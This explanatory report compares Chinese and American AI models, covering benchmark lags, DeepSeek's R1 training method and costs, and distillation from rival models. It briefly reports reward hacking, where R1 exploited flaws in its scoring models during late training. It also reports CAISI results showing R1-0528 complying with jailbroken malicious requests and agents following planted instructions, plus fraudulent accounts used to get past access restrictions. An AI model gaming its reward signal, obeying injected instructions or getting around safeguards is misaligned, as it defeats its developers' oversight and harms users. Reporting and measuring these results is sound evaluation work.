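In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that made it less capable elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but his suspicion fits the difference between K3's public rankings and its hacking results. Moonshot may instead have trained K3 mainly for coding and office work and given hacking little attention. The public scores would then be accurate for those subjects but would not show how capable K3 is in others.

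### Differences between subjects

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on GLM-5.2, which makes the variation between subjects easier to see. The American model in this comparison is Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, one of the strongest CAISI tested.

The two models were about level in mathematics. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 secondary-school competition problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98 percent and Mythos Preview at 95 percent, a difference of less than two problems. Both scored above 95 percent on the other two maths tests, so these school-level problems do not show which model would do better at research mathematics.

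The gap in science was modest. GLM-5.2 was less than two points behind on GPQA-Diamond and more than eight behind on FrontierScience. In programming, the gap varied by test. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Mythos Preview 90 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. The gap was similarly large on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent.

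Abstract reasoning also seems to be a weak subject, since V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern in 2025, slightly beating GPT-5 on SMT 2025 but scoring 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on the hacking test Cybench. Models from three developers have therefore had similar strengths and weaknesses.

The difference between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, CAISI's private test, matters most to anyone who relies on public rankings. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and the model topped one global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model completes a programming job by itself. On PortBench, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60 percent.

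Either tuning for public tests or the length of the work could explain GLM-5.2's drop. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program, while SWE-Bench Verified requires it to repair an existing one. The American GPT-5.4 mini also had a similar drop, which suggests that cheaper models in general may struggle with long jobs. In either case, public coding tests understate how far behind GLM-5.2 was on long and unfamiliar work.

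Some Chinese experts describe the same weakness. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

### GLM-5.3 and the lag in December 2026

AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking ability have since shrunk. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months, but it later put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older at all four levels of difficulty. It was still unclear whether an open-weight model could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

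Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

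GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is close to the 57 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. In September, an American developer also found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). By these results, Z.ai matched at least part of the April jump in about four months.

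The committees argue that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking, but the lag in their own example is about five months, only slightly shorter. More importantly, they say the earlier American model was considered too dangerous for general release, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. The committees were also arguing for new restrictions, and they did not name the developer behind the finding.

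GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported in October that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security research company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

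GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's performance on exploitation tests without a new pretrained base, according to Z.ai's model card. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. A weak result in one subject can therefore improve within months, which supports the idea that developers' training priorities partly determine which subjects lag. GLM-5.3 also ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects, KrASIA reported.

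The most recent broad comparison of general ability dates from October, when Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3.1 Pro three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. That comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 and M4. Careful tests of new models take time; CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 about a month after each model's release.

Comparing public release dates also makes Chinese developers look closer than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026) estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American company holds a finished model for three months and a Chinese company holds its own for one week, a public lag of five months means the Chinese company finished its model almost eight months after the American one.

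The lag could also grow to as much as nine months, according to a forecast reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). For now, the evidence best supports a lag of about four to six months in general ability between the two countries' public models. This estimate rests mainly on Epoch's scores for K2.6 and K3, CAISI's match for GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3's hacking results. The lag is shorter on popular coding tests and probably longer than six months on long tasks that developers have not seen before.

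## DeepSeek's 2025 models as a case of fast following

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it worked on a problem longer. It kept the rest of the training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a rival, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. It published R1's weights and described the training in detail, so outsiders can see how DeepSeek caught up more clearly than they can in most other cases.

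To build R1, DeepSeek first pretrained a general model, V3, which it released in December 2024, and then used reinforcement learning to make that model reason at length.

### The V3 base model

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or about one eighteenth, are used for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The experts are small networks inside the model's layers. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging such models, explains that a router scores 256 experts for each token and activates the eight with the highest scores.

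If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects only which experts the router picks, and the original score still determines how much each chosen expert contributes.

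DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs for long texts. A language model produces each token using information from the earlier ones, through a process called attention. For each earlier token, it stores keys, which determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry its information. In a long conversation, these can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 compresses the keys and values for each token into one much shorter list of numbers and stores that, along with a small key that records the token's position. DeepSeek calls this multi-head latent attention and had already used it in V2.

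DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections to other chips, to comply with export controls the United States introduced in 2022. Slow connections are a particular problem for a model whose experts are spread across many chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves data between chips while the chips are calculating, which hides most of the delay. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster calculation. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months.

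### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For the second stage, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had proposed in 2024, before o1-preview came out. The usual alternative, PPO, uses a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict from a partial answer how well the finished answer will score. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the prediction is difficult when the model may later correct a mistake. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing the scores of several complete answers to the same question.

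*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this worked for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained directly from V3's base without first showing it examples of good answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. For a maths problem, a program compared each final answer with the known solution and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, a program ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

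GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. Leaving aside the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the four correct answers more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely. If 12 answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only about 0.6, so a correct answer counts for more on questions the model usually gets wrong.

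If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore works only on problems the base model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason DeepSeek needed a strong base such as V3.

To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of an answer, and it penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

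R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. When it answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7 percent. The model also increasingly checked and revised its work during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

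R1-Zero learned to reason by building on V3, whose pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. American companies have separately accused DeepSeek of deliberate distillation.

GRPO was probably not essential either. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less computation and tuning.

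### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make a usable product, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and first trained it on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek had the resulting model generate many answers and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and used the whole collection for another round of training.

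A final round of reinforcement learning combined problems with checkable answers and general requests. Separate models scored the answers to the general requests for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training on these scores, the model began to exploit flaws in the scoring models, earning higher rewards while getting worse at programming problems.

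The table compares V3 and R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the test conditions may have differed.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
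| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek had quickly reproduced OpenAI's new training method. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in competitive programming, both areas where a computer can check the answers. It remained far behind on factual recall, which depends more on pretraining. The second stage of training had doubled V3's score on AIME, a mathematics test, but added only five points on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

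OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release the full model until April 2025.

### The cost dispute

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

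The figure behind that fear, about $5.6 million, was for V3 and had appeared a month earlier in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip-hours used in V3's official training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, training on longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million.

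DeepSeek stated that this calculation left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. It also leaves out salaries. It can't include training the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's second stage, because training R1-Zero alone took 101,000 chip-hours, while V3's entire second stage took only 5,000. A company that owns its chips also has to pay for them in advance, and 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

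Comparisons with American models often did not account for these limits. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Unless both figures cover the same items, their ratio is a poor measure of efficiency.

DeepSeek later gave a figure for R1 as well, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Training R1-Zero, preparing the data and training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. This figure covers adding reasoning to V3, but not training V3 itself or the preliminary experiments on a smaller model. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million by this accounting.

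Counting arithmetic operations avoids the question of prices. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, including its base model, and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added relatively little compute.

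If the guess is right, DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of o1's computation. This would not mean that DeepSeek could have invented reasoning models for a tenth of the cost, because OpenAI had to discover that the approach worked, while DeepSeek already knew that when it began its final training runs. Epoch AI also considers many claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

### The later 2025 releases

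DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, in May 2025, followed by V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. It built all three on V3 instead of pretraining a new model. The ECI scores in the table come from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. The R1 row shows o3-mini, which OpenAI released 11 days after R1. The other rows show the highest-scoring American model available at the time.

| DeepSeek model | Release date | ECI | American model | ECI | Gap |
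|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.3 | o3-mini | 141.0 | 1.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 | 5.0 |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 138.5 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11.5 |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 9.4 |

V3.1's score probably exaggerates the gap in August. Its uncertainty interval runs from 135.1 to 143.0, and CAISI considered it better than both versions of R1. But even at the top of that interval, V3.1 would have been seven points behind GPT-5, so DeepSeek had clearly lost ground since January.

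In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other government agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all the performance tests. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

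CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. It found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks at an average cost 35 percent lower. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it needs more tokens to finish the work. In 2026, however, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

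The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. These results do not measure how far behind DeepSeek was in ability.

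US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI "dominates". CAISI's tests support the claim that American models led in September 2025, but the announcement did not estimate the lead in months. It also showed that DeepSeek was winning users despite being behind, with downloads of its models on model-sharing platforms up nearly 1,000 percent since January.

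### V3.2 and the distance to closed models

DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the performance gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". It gave three reasons: open models handled long texts inefficiently, their developers spent too little computation on the second stage of training, and the models were worse as agents at following instructions and adapting to new tasks. DeepSeek had some reason to stress the problem because it was presenting V3.2 as a partial solution, but a developer rarely benefits from announcing that its competitors are improving faster.

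V3.2 uses sparse attention to reduce the computation needed for long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. V3.2 adds a small network that quickly scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 with the highest scores to the main attention mechanism. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 1.6 percent of them. The small network still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less computation than ordinary attention.

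DeepSeek also expanded reinforcement learning. R1's second stage had used about 5.5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, while V3.2's used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. To supply enough tasks for agents, DeepSeek had a model build 1,827 artificial environments with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a three-day trip under strict rules about budgets, hotels and restaurants.

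DeepSeek also changed GRPO in V3.2, which still subtracts the group's average reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the correct answers would have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The change makes the model learn relatively more from questions it gets right about half the time. A question with one correct answer in 16 used to have about half as much total influence as one with eight, and now has about a quarter as much.

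In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2 came close to GPT-5 on reasoning. It scored 93.1 percent on AIME 2025, against 94.6 for GPT-5 and 95.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. But it was well behind on some broader tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, it scored 25.1 percent, against 37.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. On MCP-Mark, which tests the use of software tools, it scored 38.0 percent, against 50.9 for GPT-5. This helps explain why DeepSeek could call V3.2 comparable to GPT-5, then four months old, while V3.2 was eight months behind the frontier on Epoch's broader index.

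In an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek let the model reason for longer. It reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and solved 10 of 12 problems from that year's university programming final. Its Codeforces rating of 2701 almost matched Gemini 3 Pro's 2708, but it used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek had partly made up for a weaker model by using more computation on each answer. A company with few chips can do that in a competition, but less easily for millions of customers, so DeepSeek trained the standard V3.2 to give shorter answers.

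Sparse attention may have weakened the models that use it. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) puts open-weight models about six months behind closed ones and says the gap has been widening again since around the time their developers adopted sparse attention. This timing is weak evidence that sparse attention caused the widening. DeepSeek also described a widening gap in December 2025, but blamed it on open models' reliance on ordinary attention. It found no substantial loss in performance when it compared an experimental version of V3.2, which uses sparse attention, with its predecessor, and the sparse model scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts.

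### Competing explanations for January 2025

V3 was a poor test of US export controls, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800 chips legally before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. R1's release still convinced some people that the controls had failed, since a Chinese start-up had come close to OpenAI in four months.

DeepSeek's later models suggest that a shortage of computation did hold the company back. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower knowledge to less training computation and says the company plans to expand pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that V3.1 took 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times as many. DeepSeek also had less money than OpenAI, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference export controls caused. They are still evidence against the claim that DeepSeek had made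 large amounts of computation unnecessary.

A calmer interpretation was that V3 continued a normal trend towards cheaper models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. Other developers reached similar efficiency later in 2025, which supports this view. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched R1's ECI score in August with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than R1 had needed, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost six points higher than R1 in November with 4.2 × 10²⁴.

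R1 probably came so close to o1 because a new training method had arrived, not only because costs were gradually falling. Epoch AI argues that reasoning improved efficiency much more than most other innovations, and several developers reproduced it within months. OpenAI had only a short head start, and DeepSeek needed just 147,000 chip-hours to add the method to an existing model. DeepSeek kept improving, but it fell further behind on the ECI as American companies put more computation into reasoning models.

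Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, later came close to the frontier too, so the episode was not entirely a one-off. But DeepSeek's own releases fit a combination of ordinary efficiency gains and a temporary boost from a method that took few resources to copy. If that is right, a follower with little computation is likely to come closest to the leader soon after a new method appears, and to lose ground once the leader has had time to scale it up.

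## Distillation: training on a rival's answers

When OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek learned that reasoning models were possible but had to work out the training method itself. Distillation lets a follower learn directly from the leader's model by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student.

The developer starts with a large set of questions, such as maths problems, programming tasks or requests that customers might make. The teacher answers each one, often several times, and the developer filters the answers with automatic checks like those used in reinforcement learning. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. Pretraining works the same way, but on far more text of much lower average quality.

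The collection of answers can be small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The news agency Reuters reviewed the paper, among other documents, for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to a company short of computing power because it pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it repeatedly.

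### Full probabilities and plain text

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced distillation in 2015, in a form that gives the student much more information: the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, and q(v) the student's. The student's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

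Hinton's method also flattens both sets of probabilities. A model gives each token v a raw score z(v) and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T). Raising the temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The student then learns more about the teacher's less likely choices, including which of them scored close to the top choice.

A student trained only on the teacher's text has to use a simpler loss, −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose a sentence begins "The house was very", and the teacher gives "large" a probability of 70 percent, "big" 25 percent and "tall" 5 percent. The student gives them 50, 25 and 25 percent. Training on the full probabilities raises the student's score for "large", lowers its score for "tall" and leaves "big" alone, because the student's probability for "big" already matches the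 teacher's. Training only on the teacher's choice of "large" lowers the student's scores for "big" and "tall" equally.

Over many samples, the teacher would write "big" a quarter of the time, and the average of the simpler loss would equal the full loss. The student can therefore eventually learn the same thing from text, but the developer needs more of it.

Companies with closed models generally sell only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Most customers need nothing more, and the full probabilities would let a rival train a student model with fewer questions. Developers of reasoning models also tend to hide much of the model's reasoning, because a student can learn more from the steps than from the final answer alone. OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns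 to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Developers of open-weight models cannot protect them this way, since anyone who downloads the weights can calculate every probability.

Some specialists avoid the word "distillation" for training on another model's text, because it differs from Hinton's method. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, prefers "synthetic data", and Epoch AI calls the usual label inaccurate. Governments and companies use "distillation" for both methods.

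### What a student gains

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 give some of the clearest measurements of distillation. The company trained several smaller models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1's training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The table shows Epoch's comparison of the results.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
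|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests. It uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, but R1 has 671 billion in total, about 21 times as many as the student.

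Smaller students lost more, especially on the harder tests. The smallest still solved 84 percent of the MATH problems, but its AIME score was little more than a third of R1's. It scored 34 percent on GPQA Diamond, only a little better than the roughly 25 percent a model would get by guessing among the four possible answers to each question.

This extra training took little compute. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for R1. The comparison exaggerates the saving, however, because it leaves out the pretraining Alibaba had already done on the student. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32-billion-parameter version, almost as many as R1 needed in total.

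DeepSeek also tested whether the student model could have learned to reason without a teacher. It ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, much as it had done with V3 to make R1-Zero, and the model scored 47 percent on AIME. Distillation worked better, at least for a small model, taking the same base to 72.6 percent with much less computation.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate from such results how much compute distillation saves. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with similar scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the subject, so Epoch looked for broader evidence.

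Epoch found two rough comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The second comparison is between OpenAI's "mini" models and the larger models OpenAI distilled them from. The mini models' speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

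From this, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by several times, even across a broad range of subjects. Chinese developers' shortage is larger than that. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation made compute go four times as far, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about as well as one with four tenths, which would put it much closer to the leader but still behind.

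### Where the gains stop

A student model learns mainly what its developer asks the teacher about. Training on answers to coding and maths questions can produce a model that does well on benchmarks in those subjects but worse elsewhere. Epoch notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall, even though OpenAI had full access to the teacher.

Distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking tests than on popular benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have paid little attention to hacking.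 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released a month later, was much better at hacking, so the American companies' filters did not prevent every Chinese developer from gaining the skill.

Distillation also can't replace the follower's own reinforcement learning. A model that works for hours in unfamiliar software must practice recovering from its own mistakes, but the teacher's answers contain the teacher's mistakes instead. Epoch, citing Lambert, expects followers will still have to build practice environments and run the training themselves.

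Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. In the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1, a model can learn about correctness only from questions it sometimes gets right. If a model solves a type of problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about an 8 percent chance of containing a correct answer. If distillation raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to about 81 percent, and most groups give the model something to learn from. A follower can therefore use a rival's answers to get through the slowest part of the training, then continue alone.

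Whether a student can overtake its teacher depends partly on this later training. Filtering the teacher's answers can also help a little. If the teacher solves a problem in six of ten attempts and the developer trains the student on only those six answers, the student may learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher. But the teacher can't supply correct answers to problems it never solves. Epoch thinks new methods are the only option that could take a follower past the frontier, and sees distillation mainly as a way to catch up.

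The follower also has to wait until the leader offers a model to customers before it can start collecting answers, and then it needs time to filter them and train on them. If the leader keeps its best model to itself or sells it only to selected customers, the follower has to learn from an older one.

### Evidence of use on a large scale

The first detailed figures came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs,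 according to Just Security.

Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic said seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, had carried out distillation attacks in that period. Constantin reports more than 23 million exchanges tied to Moonshot, almost seven times the February figure. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the total for suspected campaigns involving Alibaba,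 Moonshot and Z.ai at nearly 200 million exchanges. The periods may overlap, so adding these figures could count some exchanges twice.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the developers gained, because an exchange can be anything from a one-line reply to a long programming session, and a developer may discard most of what it collects. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's mathematical ability to a student model with about 800,000 examples, so 16 million good exchanges would be plenty. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many as were used to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's second stage of training.

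Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions, because only Anthropic can see its customers' traffic. The company also competes with the developers it accuses, and it used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a similar accusation, naming six Chinese companies as running industrial-scale campaigns, according to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026). But the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from American AI companies.

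Chinese documents provide more independent evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several software agents should divide a programming problem, and training a smaller model to do the same.

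Reuters also found companies building software to automate the work, and specialists preparing training material. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although they contain no instruction to use American models. These records leave little doubt that the practice is widespread. But the papers Reuters described mostly concern small or specialised models, so they are much weaker evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot built its best ones.

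### Standard practice and the law

Both sides agree that distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic says the method is widely used and that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the company objects to rivals using Claude's answers without permission.

At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that was theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official's account published by AsiaOne.

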